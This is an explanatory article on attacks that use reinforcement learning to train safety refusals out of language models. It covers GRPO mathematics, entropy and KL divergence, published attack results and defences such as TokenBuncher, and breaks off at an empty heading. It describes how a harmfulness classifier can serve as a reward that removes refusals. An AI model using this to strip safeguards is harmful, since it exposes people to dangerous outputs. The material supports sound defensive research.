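# Reinforcement-learning attacks on the safety training of language models: entropy, efficiency against supervised attacks, and defences

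## What is a harmful fine-tuning attack, and how does training by reward differ from training by example?

A harmful fine-tuning attack is further training that makes a language model comply with requests its developer trained it to refuse. A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Everything it has learned is stored in its parameters, or weights, which usually number in the billions. Fine-tuning adjusts these weights with a comparatively small amount of extra training. The attack uses the same procedure that businesses use for ordinary purposes, such as getting better legal summaries or answers in a house style.

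Safety alignment is the training that produces the refusals. Pre-training teaches a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which does not by itself make the model decline a request for a phishing email. Developers add the refusals afterwards, mostly by two methods that were later also used to remove them. In supervised fine-tuning, which is training by example, people or other models write good answers to sample requests, including refusals of the dangerous ones, and the model learns to reproduce them. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) points out that the result depends on how much the written examples cover. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is training by reward, people compare answers and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their preferences. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward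 model scores highly.

Both methods write the safety rules into the parameters. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, observed that this restrains a model while it answers users but was not designed to survive later training. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) cites work suggesting that a model can still internally represent a request as harmful while answering it. If that is right, recognising harm and refusing are partly separate, and an attack need only disrupt the refusing.

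### Who can retrain a model

An outsider can change a model's parameters in two settings. In the first, the developer publishes the parameters, and anyone can download the open-weight model and train it on their own hardware, with any algorithm and without oversight. The developer cannot repair a downloaded copy, so, as Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *TokenBuncher*, any protection has to be in the model before release. Attackers may be well funded. When OpenAI prepared to release its open-weight gpt-oss models, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an adversary with machine-learning expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but did not assume that this adversary could build a comparable model from scratch.

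The other setting is a hosted fine-tuning service. The customer uploads training data, and the company runs the training and gives the customer access to the customised model, but keeps the weights on its own servers. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, sets out the standard description of this setting, in which the customer controls the data and the company controls everything else. The company can filter the upload, alter the training algorithm or test the finished model before serving it. It also bears more responsibility, since any harmful output comes from its own machines. Harmful fine-tuning doesn't require an attacker, because a customer may unknowingly upload a data set that contains harmful material.

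### Training by example

A supervised attack needs a set of harmful requests, each paired with an answer that complies. Write $x$ for a request, $y$ for the answer supplied with it, $y_t$ for the answer's $t$-th token, and $\pi_\theta$ for the probabilities that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns. Training then minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

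where $D$ is the data set, $T$ is the length of the answer and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer that comes before token $t$. At each position the model sees the request and the supplied answer so far, and the loss records how improbable it found the next supplied token. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6 to the loss, one at 0.5 adds about 0.7, and one at 0.99 adds almost nothing. Lowering the total means making the supplied answers more likely, and most of the pressure falls on tokens the model would rarely have chosen.

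Developers use the same loss to teach refusals, but with different answers in the data. The loss applies equally to every token, so when the answers come from another source, it pushes the model towards that source's phrasing, format and mistakes as well as towards compliance.

### Training by reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) does without supplied answers. Feng and colleagues break one round of it into four stages:

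1. Rollout: the model writes one or more answers of its own to a prompt. Each such answer is a rollout, and the model, seen as a probability distribution over answers, is the policy.
2. Reward: a scoring function gives each answer a number.
3. Advantage: the algorithm works out how much better or worse each answer scored than some average.
4. Update: the parameters shift so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

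Suppose a company is training a maths tutor, and the model writes four answers to one problem, only one of them correct. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. In the simplest form of the calculation, each answer's advantage is its score minus the average of 0.25, which gives +0.75 for the correct answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. The update makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the correct answer, and the next round starts from this slightly changed model. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm common in the attack studies, compares several answers to the same prompt in this way but also rescales the differences.

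In symbols, RL maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]$$

where $R$ is the scoring function. The part to notice is the source of $y$. In the supervised loss it comes from the data set, and here it comes from $\pi_\theta$, the model itself. Otherwise the two are closer relatives than they look. Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Bait*, a paper on defending hosted RL services, write a simplified RL update as the supervised loss on the model's own answers, with each answer weighted by its advantage. An answer with an advantage of zero teaches the model nothing, and one with a negative advantage is an example to avoid, which plain supervised training has no way to express.

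The procedure trains the model towards whatever the scoring function rewards. Rewarding correct algebra makes the model better at algebra, and rewarding polite refusals makes it more cautious. An RL attack uses a scoring function that rates harmful answers above refusals.

| | Training by example | Training by reward |
|---|---|---|
| The trainer supplies | Prompts and finished answers | Prompts and a scoring function |
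| The answers come from | A person or another model | The model in training |
| Each update | Raises the likelihood of every supplied answer | Raises the likelihood of answers with above-average scores and lowers that of the rest |
| The trainer gets stuck without | Suitable answers | Answers that differ in score |

The supervised attack needs harmful answers of decent quality, which someone has to write or get from a model that already complies. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *HarmRLVR*, count this as a significant burden. The RL attack instead needs a way to score answers, and scoring an answer is often easier than writing one. In Feng and colleagues' comparison of the two attacks, the RL version used the same harmful requests as the supervised version, dropped the answers, and took its scores from a model trained to tell safe answers from unsafe ones. Such models exist because platforms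 need them for moderation.

Hosted services now sell both kinds of training, and the customer controls different parts of each. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide, supervised fine-tuning uses fixed "correct" answers, while reinforcement fine-tuning uses a programmable grader to score whatever the model produces. (OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform, and according to its *Deprecations* page, the remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027.) In the kind of service that Huang and colleagues examine in *Bait*, the customer chooses the prompts and computes the scores, and the provider generates the answers and updates the parameters. A filter that checks the customer's upload for harmful answers will find none, because the model has not written them yet. The provider does, however, see the prompts, answers and scores during training.

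However, RL can only reinforce answers that the model produces during training. The same OpenAI guide warns that reinforcement fine-tuning cannot improve a model with a 0% success rate at a task, since there is never a good answer to reinforce. An attacker would face this problem with an aligned model that always refused harmful requests in nearly the same words. How close real models come to this depends on how varied their answers are, which is usually measured by entropy.

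### Entropy and KL divergence

At each step a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary $V$. With $c$ for the text so far and $Y$ for the next token, the entropy of that step is

$$H(Y\mid c) = -\sum_{v\in V} p_\theta(v\mid c)\,\log p_\theta(v\mid c)$$

It is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when every token is equally likely. The average over all $T$ steps of an answer is its response entropy:

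$$\bar{H}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(Y\mid x, y_{<t})$$

Feng and colleagues use these definitions. They distinguish entropy from perplexity, a related measure of how probable the particular tokens in a text are under the model. Entropy describes the full range of tokens the model could choose at each step, including those it did not pick.

In this invented example, the first token can only be "Sorry", "I" or "Sure". Entropy is calculated with natural logarithms, so its maximum for three tokens is about 1.10.

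| Distribution | "Sorry" | "I" | "Sure" | Entropy | KL divergence from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.09 | 1.68 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.11 | 4.45 |

Distribution A has low entropy and B has high entropy. In a hundred answers, a model with distribution A would open with "Sure" about once and a model with B about thirty times, so RL would have far more of these openings to score under B. But C has exactly the same entropy as A, and a model with C would open with "Sure" nearly always. Entropy measures how spread out the choices are, not which choice is most likely, so a model that always refuses can have the same entropy as one that always complies.

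Averaging entropy over an answer can also obscure uncertainty at the token that matters most for safety. Suppose a hundred-token answer has an entropy of 1.09 at the first token, where the model is undecided about refusing, and 0.10 at each of the other 99. Its response entropy is 0.11, compared with 0.10 if the first token were as settled as the rest.

The last column of the table gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Roughly, it is the average increase in log probability, from the old distribution to the new one, of tokens drawn from the new one. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate, so it detects the move from A to C, which entropy misses. Unlike an ordinary distance, it depends on the direction of measurement: B measured from A is 1.68, while A measured from B is 0.81.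 RL training commonly subtracts a KL penalty from the reward to keep the policy from straying too far from a reference model, usually the model before training.

### From ten examples to a scoring function

The first demonstrations, which several groups published in October and November 2023, used supervised training. In the best-known one, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two models that were current at the time, GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's hosted service and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. They tested the models on 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5, and their "harmfulness rate" is the share of answers that received a 5.

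Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised that rate from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, at a cost of less than $0.20. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, ten examples (five parameter updates) raised it from 0.3% to 50.0%, and a hundred examples raised it to 80.0%. The developers had used thousands or even millions of data points for the safety training that these few examples undid. Qi and colleagues took this imbalance as a sign that safety training at the time made only "relatively surface-level changes" to a model.

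Their results with harmless data support that reading. One pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers, raised the harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat, although no attack was intended. Both models are long superseded, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but the finding shaped later work.

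Providers responded by filtering uploaded data. According to the survey by Huang and colleagues, later attack studies either disguised the harmful text or searched for harmless-looking data that still weakened refusals. Most of these attacks relied on the text that customers upload, and defences were designed on the assumption that attacks would take this form.

The survey lists an early study of harmful training on preferences by Yi and colleagues, also from October 2023. It combined supervised training with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from fixed pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. The usual reference for harmful RL is Rosati and colleagues (2024), *Defending against Reverse Preference Attacks is Difficult*. Liu and colleagues describe it as the first exploration of the subject, covering DPO and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO.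 By their account, it found that such training could be more destructive than supervised attacks. Because Yi and colleagues had already used DPO, "first" is safest as a claim about PPO. Standard DPO is a poor guide to how RL attacks behave because, unlike PPO, it does not sample and score the model's own answers during training.

Researchers turned to RL in 2025. To help OpenAI decide whether to release gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues trained the model further with RL that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. They reported refusal rates near 0%, while scores held up on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions. In the same year, Feng and colleagues compared supervised and RL attacks on three models, and Liu and colleagues did so on five. Only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was tested in both studies.

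Few published attacks so far use reinforcement learning (RL). In the survey's table of 23 attacks, which runs to October 2025, only two list GRPO as the training method, and both date from that autumn. The count is slightly low, because the table classes the gpt-oss study as supervised training although the study describes RL as its main method.

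## How can a reward signal turn a rare answer into the usual one?

Reinforcement learning (RL) makes a rare answer common through repeated small updates. When the model happens to produce the answer and it scores well, the update makes that answer slightly more likely, so it turns up a little more often in the next round of sampling.

Suppose a customer-service model replies formally 98% of the time and informally 2% of the time. Its trainer wants informal replies, so the scoring function gives each informal reply 1 and each formal reply 0. Similarly, an aligned model may comply with a small share of harmful requests and refuse the rest, and its refusals correspond to the formal replies.

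### How GRPO scores a group

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, gives the full formula for the advantage. If the model writes $G$ answers with rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i-\bar{R}}{\sigma_R},\qquad \bar{R}=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j,\qquad \sigma_R=\sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(R_j-\bar{R})^2}$$

That is the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.

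Suppose the model writes four replies and only the last is informal. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Subtracting the mean gives −0.25 three times and +0.75 once, the same numbers as in the earlier maths tutor example. Dividing these by the standard deviation gives about −0.58 three times and +1.73 once.

Every token in a reply gets the same advantage, so if the informal reply also mentioned the weather, the update would reinforce that remark along with the friendly greeting. Over many groups, the effects on incidental details like this tend to cancel out, unless the scoring function rewards those details.

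OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's frequent use of the word "goblin" to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. Use of the word rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. In 76.2% of the data sets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins above answers to the same problem that did not. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", and the habit also spread to answers given without that personality. OpenAI later found many creature words in the supervised training data for GPT-5.5, so RL may not explain all of the growth.

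### When all the answers agree

If all four replies are formal, or all four are informal, every reward equals the group mean and every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero. Every advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing from the group.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call such groups silent. If each reply is informal with probability $p$, a group of $G$ replies is silent with probability

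$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

When the rewarded answer appears 2% of the time, a group of four answers is mixed about 7.8% of the time and otherwise silent. At 50%, it is mixed 87.5% of the time. Silent groups are also common in ordinary RL. Bay and Yearick calculated from measured solve rates for 215,608 maths problems that 44% of groups of eight answers would be silent.

They also worked out how much a mixed group teaches. Let $k$ of the $G$ replies earn the reward. Write $\bar{s}_+$ for the average direction in parameter space that makes the rewarded replies more likely, and $\bar{s}_-$ for the same average over the unrewarded replies. The GRPO update for that prompt, leaving aside the KL penalty and the limits that GRPO puts on large changes, is exactly

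$$g=\sigma_R\,(\bar{s}_+-\bar{s}_-),\qquad \sigma_R=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

The difference in brackets moves the model towards informal replies and away from formal ones, and the standard deviation scales the step. The standard deviation is 0.43 when one reply in four is informal and 0.50 when the group is evenly split, so a group with a single informal reply trains the model nearly as much as a balanced one. When informal replies are rare, training is slow mainly because most groups contain none.

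The algorithms in the paper's title differ in how they handle this standard deviation. Dr. GRPO does not divide by it, so the factor is $\sigma_R^2$ instead of $\sigma_R$. DAPO discards groups whose rewards are all equal, which would have contributed nothing.

The table applies these formulas to the customer-service model. Silent groups count as zero in the average factor. The last two columns use a formula for very large groups from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025), which gives an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for a rewarded answer and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for an unrewarded one.

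| Informal replies | Mixed groups of four | Average factor, groups of four | Advantage of an informal reply, very large group | Advantage of a formal reply, very large group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.8% | 0.03 | +7.00 | −0.14 |
| 10% | 34.4% | 0.15 | +3.00 | −0.33 |
| 50% | 87.5% | 0.40 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 90% | 34.4% | 0.15 | +0.33 | −3.00 |
| 98% | 7.8% | 0.03 | +0.14 | −7.00 |

The probability of an informal reply should therefore rise slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again near the end of training. In the simplest possible model, the only adjustable number is the log-odds of an informal reply. With groups of four and a constant learning rate, raising the probability from 2% to 10% in this model takes roughly three times as many updates as raising it from 10% to 50%. In a real model, learning on one prompt also changes the answers to others, so the simple model is a guide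 to the shape of the curve but not to the number of updates.

### From one round to many

Mroueh studied what happens when the rounds repeat. His model is idealised: in each round, training finds the best possible policy, given the rewards and a KL penalty for straying from the original model. If $p_0$ is the original probability of a rewarded answer and $p_n$ the probability after round $n$, his result can be written in terms of odds:

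$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}=\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})+\varepsilon}}\right)$$

Here $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The exponential is always greater than one, so after every round the rewarded answer is more likely than it was originally, though not necessarily more likely than after the previous round. Under mild conditions the probability settles at a fixed level above the original. But if $p_0$ is zero, the probability stays at zero.

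In this idealised solution, training multiplies the original probability of every informal reply by the same number, so the relative odds of any two informal replies stay the same, and a reply that the model could never have written still does not appear. *DeepSeekMath* reported a similar pattern in practice. After RL on maths problems, the model's most frequent answer was right more often, but its chance of giving at least one right answer in many samples did not improve. The paper concluded that RL seemed to promote correct answers that were already among the model's likelier ones, rather than add fundamental ability. This result comes from one 7-billion-parameter model on two maths benchmarks, so it is at most suggestive for other models and tasks.

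### Different wording, same reward

The variety that RL needs is variety in reward. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a version of this for basic policy-gradient training, which follows the gradient of the expected reward (the direction in which small parameter changes raise it fastest). For a prompt $x$ with expected reward $V(x;\theta)$,

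$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\|\le 6\,L_{\text{out}}\,\gamma(x;\theta)\,\big(\operatorname{STD}[R(x,y)]\big)^{2/3}$$

where $L_{\text{out}}$ is the length of the answer and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the model's outputs respond to changes in its parameters. The standard deviation here covers all the answers the model might give, not just one sampled group. When it is close to zero the gradient is too, even if the model is doing badly. The result also covers PPO at the start of each of its iterations.

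Razin and colleagues looked for this problem in seven text-generation data sets, using GPT-2 and T5-base, two small models that were already old at the time. In three of the data sets, many prompts had almost no spread in reward, and RL did little to improve the answers to them. The researchers name attempts to reverse an existing behaviour as a typical cause, and removing refusals is one such attempt. Supervised training avoids this weakness because its gradient need not vanish while the supplied answers are still improbable.

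Entropy is an imperfect measure of how much rewards vary between samples. A model could write its formal reply in a hundred different ways and have high entropy, but if every version scored 0, the model would learn nothing from RL. Very low entropy over complete answers is enough to stall RL, because one answer has nearly all the probability and nearly every sample gets the same reward. In ordinary reasoning tasks, too, *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the correlation between entropy and performance depended heavily on the task.

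Entropy also depends only on the model, while the spread of rewards depends on both the model and the scoring function. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that the same reward model can produce widely spread scores for one starting policy and nearly uniform scores for another. A defender who publishes a model doesn't know which scoring function an attacker will use, but can measure entropy without knowing it. This makes entropy an attractive target for a defence, even though it doesn't match the spread of rewards exactly.

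### The entropy bound

Feng and colleagues build their defence, TokenBuncher, on this idea, and support it with a theorem that limits the policy gradient by entropy. The theorem concerns an attacker who maximises reward minus a KL penalty:

$$J(\theta)=V(\theta)-\beta K(\theta)$$

Here $V(\theta)$ is the expected reward and $K(\theta)$ is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, both averaged over prompts. The reward for answer $y$ to prompt $q$ is $R(q,y)$. The theorem treats answering as a single choice from a list of possible answers. The model gives each answer a raw score, called a logit, and a function called softmax converts the logits $z$ into probabilities. There are three assumptions:

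1. The reward is bounded: $|R(q,y)|\le R_{\max}$ for every prompt and answer.
2. The policy is still close to the reference model: $\left|\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid q)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid q)\big)\right|\le\kappa$ for every prompt and answer.
3. The logit Jacobian is bounded. The Jacobian describes how the logits respond to small changes in the parameters, and the assumption is that it turns a gradient with respect to the logits into a parameter gradient at most $L$ times as long.

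The conclusion is that

$$\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\|\le C\sqrt{\bar{H}(\pi_\theta)},\qquad C=L(R_{\max}+\beta\kappa)$$

where $\bar{H}(\pi_\theta)$ is the entropy of the policy's answers, averaged over prompts.

The proof starts with a single prompt. Write $\pi(y)$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to answer $y$. Let $A(y)=R(q,y)-\beta\log\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$, which is the reward minus that answer's part of the KL penalty. By the first two assumptions, $|A(y)|$ is never more than $A_{\max}=R_{\max}+\beta\kappa$. The gradient of $\log\pi(y)$ with respect to the logits is $e_y-\pi$, where $e_y$ is a vector with 1 in the position of answer $y$ and 0 everywhere else. So the gradient of the objective for this prompt, $J_q$, is

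$$\nabla_z J_q=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[A(y)\,(e_y-\pi)\big]$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product by the typical sizes of its two factors. Applied here, it gives

$$\|\nabla_z J_q\|\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[A(y)^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|e_y-\pi\|^2}\le A_{\max}\sqrt{1-\sum_y\pi(y)^2}$$

The sum of squared probabilities is the chance that two independent samples are the same answer, so the expression under the last root is the chance that they differ. The gradient is therefore small where samples rarely differ, which is much the same conclusion as the one from the silent groups.

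It remains to bring in entropy. Entropy is the average of $-\log\pi(y)$. Because $-\log$ is a convex function, Jensen's inequality says that this average is at least $-\log$ of the average probability:

$$H(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[-\log\pi(y)]\ge-\log\sum_y\pi(y)^2$$

Rearranging gives $\sum_y\pi(y)^2\ge e^{-H(\pi)}$, and therefore

$$1-\sum_y\pi(y)^2\le 1-e^{-H(\pi)}\le H(\pi)$$

The gradient with respect to the logits is thus at most $A_{\max}\sqrt{H(\pi)}$. By the third assumption, the parameter gradient is at most $L$ times this bound. Averaging over prompts then gives the theorem with $C=LA_{\max}=L(R_{\max}+\beta\kappa)$, because an average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average. The proof is sound, given its assumptions.

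The customer-service model shows how loose the bound can be. If "formal" and "informal" are its only two answers, two samples differ with probability 0.039 and the entropy is 0.098. With rewards of 0 and 1 and no KL penalty, the true gradient with respect to the logits has length 0.028. The theorem's upper bound is $\sqrt{0.098}$, or 0.31, which is about eleven times larger.

### What the bound does not show

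The theorem uses the entropy of complete answers, whereas Feng and colleagues measure and reduce the average entropy per token. For answers of a fixed length, the total entropy is the length times the per-token average, so hundred-token answers with an average of 0.10 per token have a total entropy of 10. The theorem's ceiling is then $C\sqrt{10}$, which is useless because the chance that two samples differ is at most 1, and this already gives a ceiling of $C$. For hundred-token answers, the theorem adds information only when the average is below 0.01 per token. The argument also works token by token, but the contributions add up, so the ceiling grows with the length of the answer.

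The theorem also uses the plain reward, while GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which enlarges the update when rewards vary little. The Cauchy–Schwarz step still works, because the squares of the GRPO advantages average to one within any group, or to zero if all the group's rewards are equal. The same dependence on entropy therefore follows.

More important for a defender, the theorem limits each step but not the total change over many steps. If the first updates make informal replies a little more common, entropy rises and the ceiling rises with it. In the two-answer example, $\sqrt{H}$ is 0.31 when 2% of replies are informal, 0.57 at 10% and 0.83 at 50%. A low ceiling at the start can mean a long delay, but the theorem doesn't give its length. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* addresses the delay more directly by analysing the time needed to reach a given improvement.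 It proves that low reward variance under the starting policy slows progress, but not that it prevents it.

The second assumption confines the result to early training. The policy usually starts as the reference model, so $\kappa$ can be zero at first, but moving informal replies from 2% to 98% requires a $\kappa$ of at least 3.9. Since $\kappa$ is multiplied by $\beta$ in the constant, a moderate increase loosens the bound without invalidating it. However, the assumption has to hold for every possible answer, including ones the reference model almost never gave, and nothing in the training guarantees a fixed limit for those.

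Averaging over prompts can hide the few on which answers still vary. Suppose a model always gives the same reply to ninety-nine prompts and is evenly split between two replies on the hundredth. The average entropy is only 0.007, yet RL can still shift the model's answers to the last prompt if the two replies earn different rewards. A small overall gradient does not guarantee a small change to the model either, because common optimisers such as Adam, the algorithms that turn gradients into parameter changes, rescale the gradient of each batch. Razin and colleagues observe that prompts with little spread in reward still contribute almost nothing after this rescaling compared with the others, so prompts with more varied rewards determine most of the step. Feng and colleagues encountered leftover variety after training a model directly for low average entropy on harmful requests. In the first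 ten steps of an RL attack, the model still produced a noticeable share of answers that earned a positive reward.

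## Does response entropy fall when refusals are trained away?

Response entropy probably doesn't fall at first when refusals are trained away, and the one published before-and-after comparison found it higher at the end of the attack. Feng and colleagues claim the opposite, that reinforcement learning (RL) attacks work by lowering entropy, but their evidence is a training run on school mathematics. A defence that lowers entropy in advance relies only on the weaker claim that RL needs some variety in responses to get started, which the entropy bound supports within its assumptions.

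### Entropy falls in mathematical training

Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, with GRPO for 1,000 steps on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The entropy of its answers was lower after 100 steps than before training, and lower still after 1,000 steps, while accuracy rose. They concluded that RL improves its target "by reducing the model's output entropy", and reasoned that a defender could use up a model's entropy on harmful requests before an attacker did. Their paper has no matching entropy curve for harmful requests during an attack.

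The GSM8K result is typical of RL for reasoning, where researchers call the pattern entropy collapse. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found a sharp early drop in every set of runs that did nothing to prevent it. According to a June 2025 blog summary of the paper, the runs covered eleven open models from four families. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain in performance. Cui and colleagues fitted the relation

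$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

where $R$ is test performance, $H$ is entropy, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Performance reaches its ceiling, $b-a$, when entropy reaches zero.

This relation cannot describe an RL attack from start to finish. A model that always gives the same refusal has zero entropy, so the equation predicts the maximum score for it, but an attacker's scoring function would give it the lowest. The equation suits models whose answers vary at first and become consistent during training. An aligned model already refuses consistently, so the attack must first make its responses more varied.

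Even in mathematics, the fall in entropy does not seem to cause the gains. Cui and colleagues devised two methods that slow the collapse. verl's *Recipe*, a page in the documentation of the verl training library, reports that these methods beat plain GRPO by an average of 2.0% on a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% on a 32-billion-parameter one. If lower entropy caused the gains, slowing its fall should have reduced them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, likewise found that minimising entropy was not enough to improve performance. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from RL training, describes some runs in which low entropy accompanied useful sharpening, and another in which entropy stayed high while accuracy rose and fell. It recommends reading entropy together with validation results.

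### The direction depends on which answers earn the reward

Cui and colleagues also derived a formula for how one update changes entropy. Suppose answer $y$ has probability $\pi(y)$ and advantage $A(y)$, and a small update of size $\eta$ adds $\eta A(y)$ to its logit. To a first approximation, its probability changes by

$$\Delta\pi(y)\approx\eta\,\pi(y)\,\big(A(y)-\bar{A}\big)$$

where $\bar{A}$ is the average advantage. Entropy is $-\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi(y)$. Since the changes in probability add up to zero, entropy changes by about $-\sum_y\Delta\pi(y)\log\pi(y)$. Substituting the first expression into the second gives

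$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\operatorname{Cov}_{y\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(y),\,A(y)\big)$$

Entropy falls when the covariance is positive, meaning that likely answers tend to score better than unlikely ones, and rises when the covariance is negative. Chen and colleagues describe both cases when they restate the formula.

In mathematics, the right answer is often the most likely one, even for a model that is wrong more often than right. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and spreads the other 70% evenly over seventy wrong answers. The right answer is then thirty times as likely as any particular wrong one. Raising its probability to 50% lowers the entropy of the final answer from 3.58 to 2.82 nats. This fits Cui and colleagues' finding that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training.

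An aligned model starts from the opposite position, because the likely answer to a harmful request is a refusal and the attacker rewards compliance. Treat the answer as a choice between two outcomes, with probability $p$ of complying. With the advantages that GRPO assigns in very large groups, the formula becomes

$$\Delta H\approx\eta\,\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

This is positive when $p$ is below one half and negative when $p$ is above one half. The table gives the entropy in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

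| Probability of complying | Entropy of the choice | Change from the next small update |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.098 | +0.54η |
| 10% | 0.325 | +0.66η |
| 50% | 0.693 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.325 | −0.66η |
| 98% | 0.098 | −0.54η |

Halfway through the attack, entropy is seven times its starting value, but it is back to that value by the end (first and last rows), so measuring it only before and after would show no change.

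*ENVS* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, states that online policy-gradient training cannot raise entropy without an explicit entropy bonus. This claim is based on the positive covariances that Cui and colleagues reported, so it holds when the likely actions are the ones that earn the reward. The first row of the table is a counterexample to the general claim.

Feng and colleagues' own results include a little evidence that entropy rises early in an attack. They examined token probabilities in the model they had trained directly for low entropy on harmful requests. Before the attack, one refusal token had nearly all the probability. After a few steps of an RL attack, the unlikely tokens had gained probability overall. When one token starts near certainty, such a shift raises entropy at that position, at least until another token dominates.

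The covariance formula is an approximation. Chen and colleagues point out that it ignores higher-order terms and clipping, which is GRPO's limit on how far one update can move a token's probability. When rewards are random, the formula gives no change in entropy, but in their experiments clipping lowered entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that the limit on decreases in probability raises entropy, while the limit on increases lowers it. Part of any measured change in entropy may therefore come from the algorithm rather than the behaviour it rewards.

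### Wording can vary more than the choice

The choice between refusing and complying can contribute at most 0.693 nats to the entropy of a complete answer. The rest comes from the wording. Let $W_r$ be the entropy of the wording when the model refuses and $W_c$ the entropy of the wording when it complies. The entropy of the complete answer is then

$$H_{\text{answer}}=H_{\text{choice}}+(1-p)\,W_r+p\,W_c$$

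Suppose refusals are 50 tokens long with an average entropy of 0.10 per token, and compliant answers are 500 tokens long with an average of 0.20. With these invented figures, $W_r$ is 5 and $W_c$ is 100. As compliance rises from 2% to 50% to 98%, the entropy of the complete answer rises from 7 to 53 to 98. The entropy of the choice between refusing and complying still rises and then falls, but the much larger increase in entropy from wording hides this.

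Length alone can have nearly the same effect. If both kinds of answer averaged 0.10 per token, the entropy of the complete answer would still rise from 6 to 49, because the compliant answers are ten times as long, but the per-token average would hardly change. Feng and colleagues use the per-token average, while Chen and colleagues define entropy over complete answers. The two measures could therefore give quite different results for the same attack.

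With $W_r$ and $W_c$ fixed, the entropy of the complete answer peaks where $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)=W_c-W_r$. If $W_c$ exceeds $W_r$ by only 3 nats, the peak is at about 95% compliance, so the total entropy would rise through most of the attack. It could fall later if the wording of compliant answers became less varied, for example because training favoured the higher-scoring ones. HarmRLVR, a study of RL attacks by Liu and colleagues, describes this sequence, in which the model tends to produce more diverse outputs early on and then gradually converges on high-scoring ones. The paper doesn't give an entropy curve for this.

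### Before and after an attack

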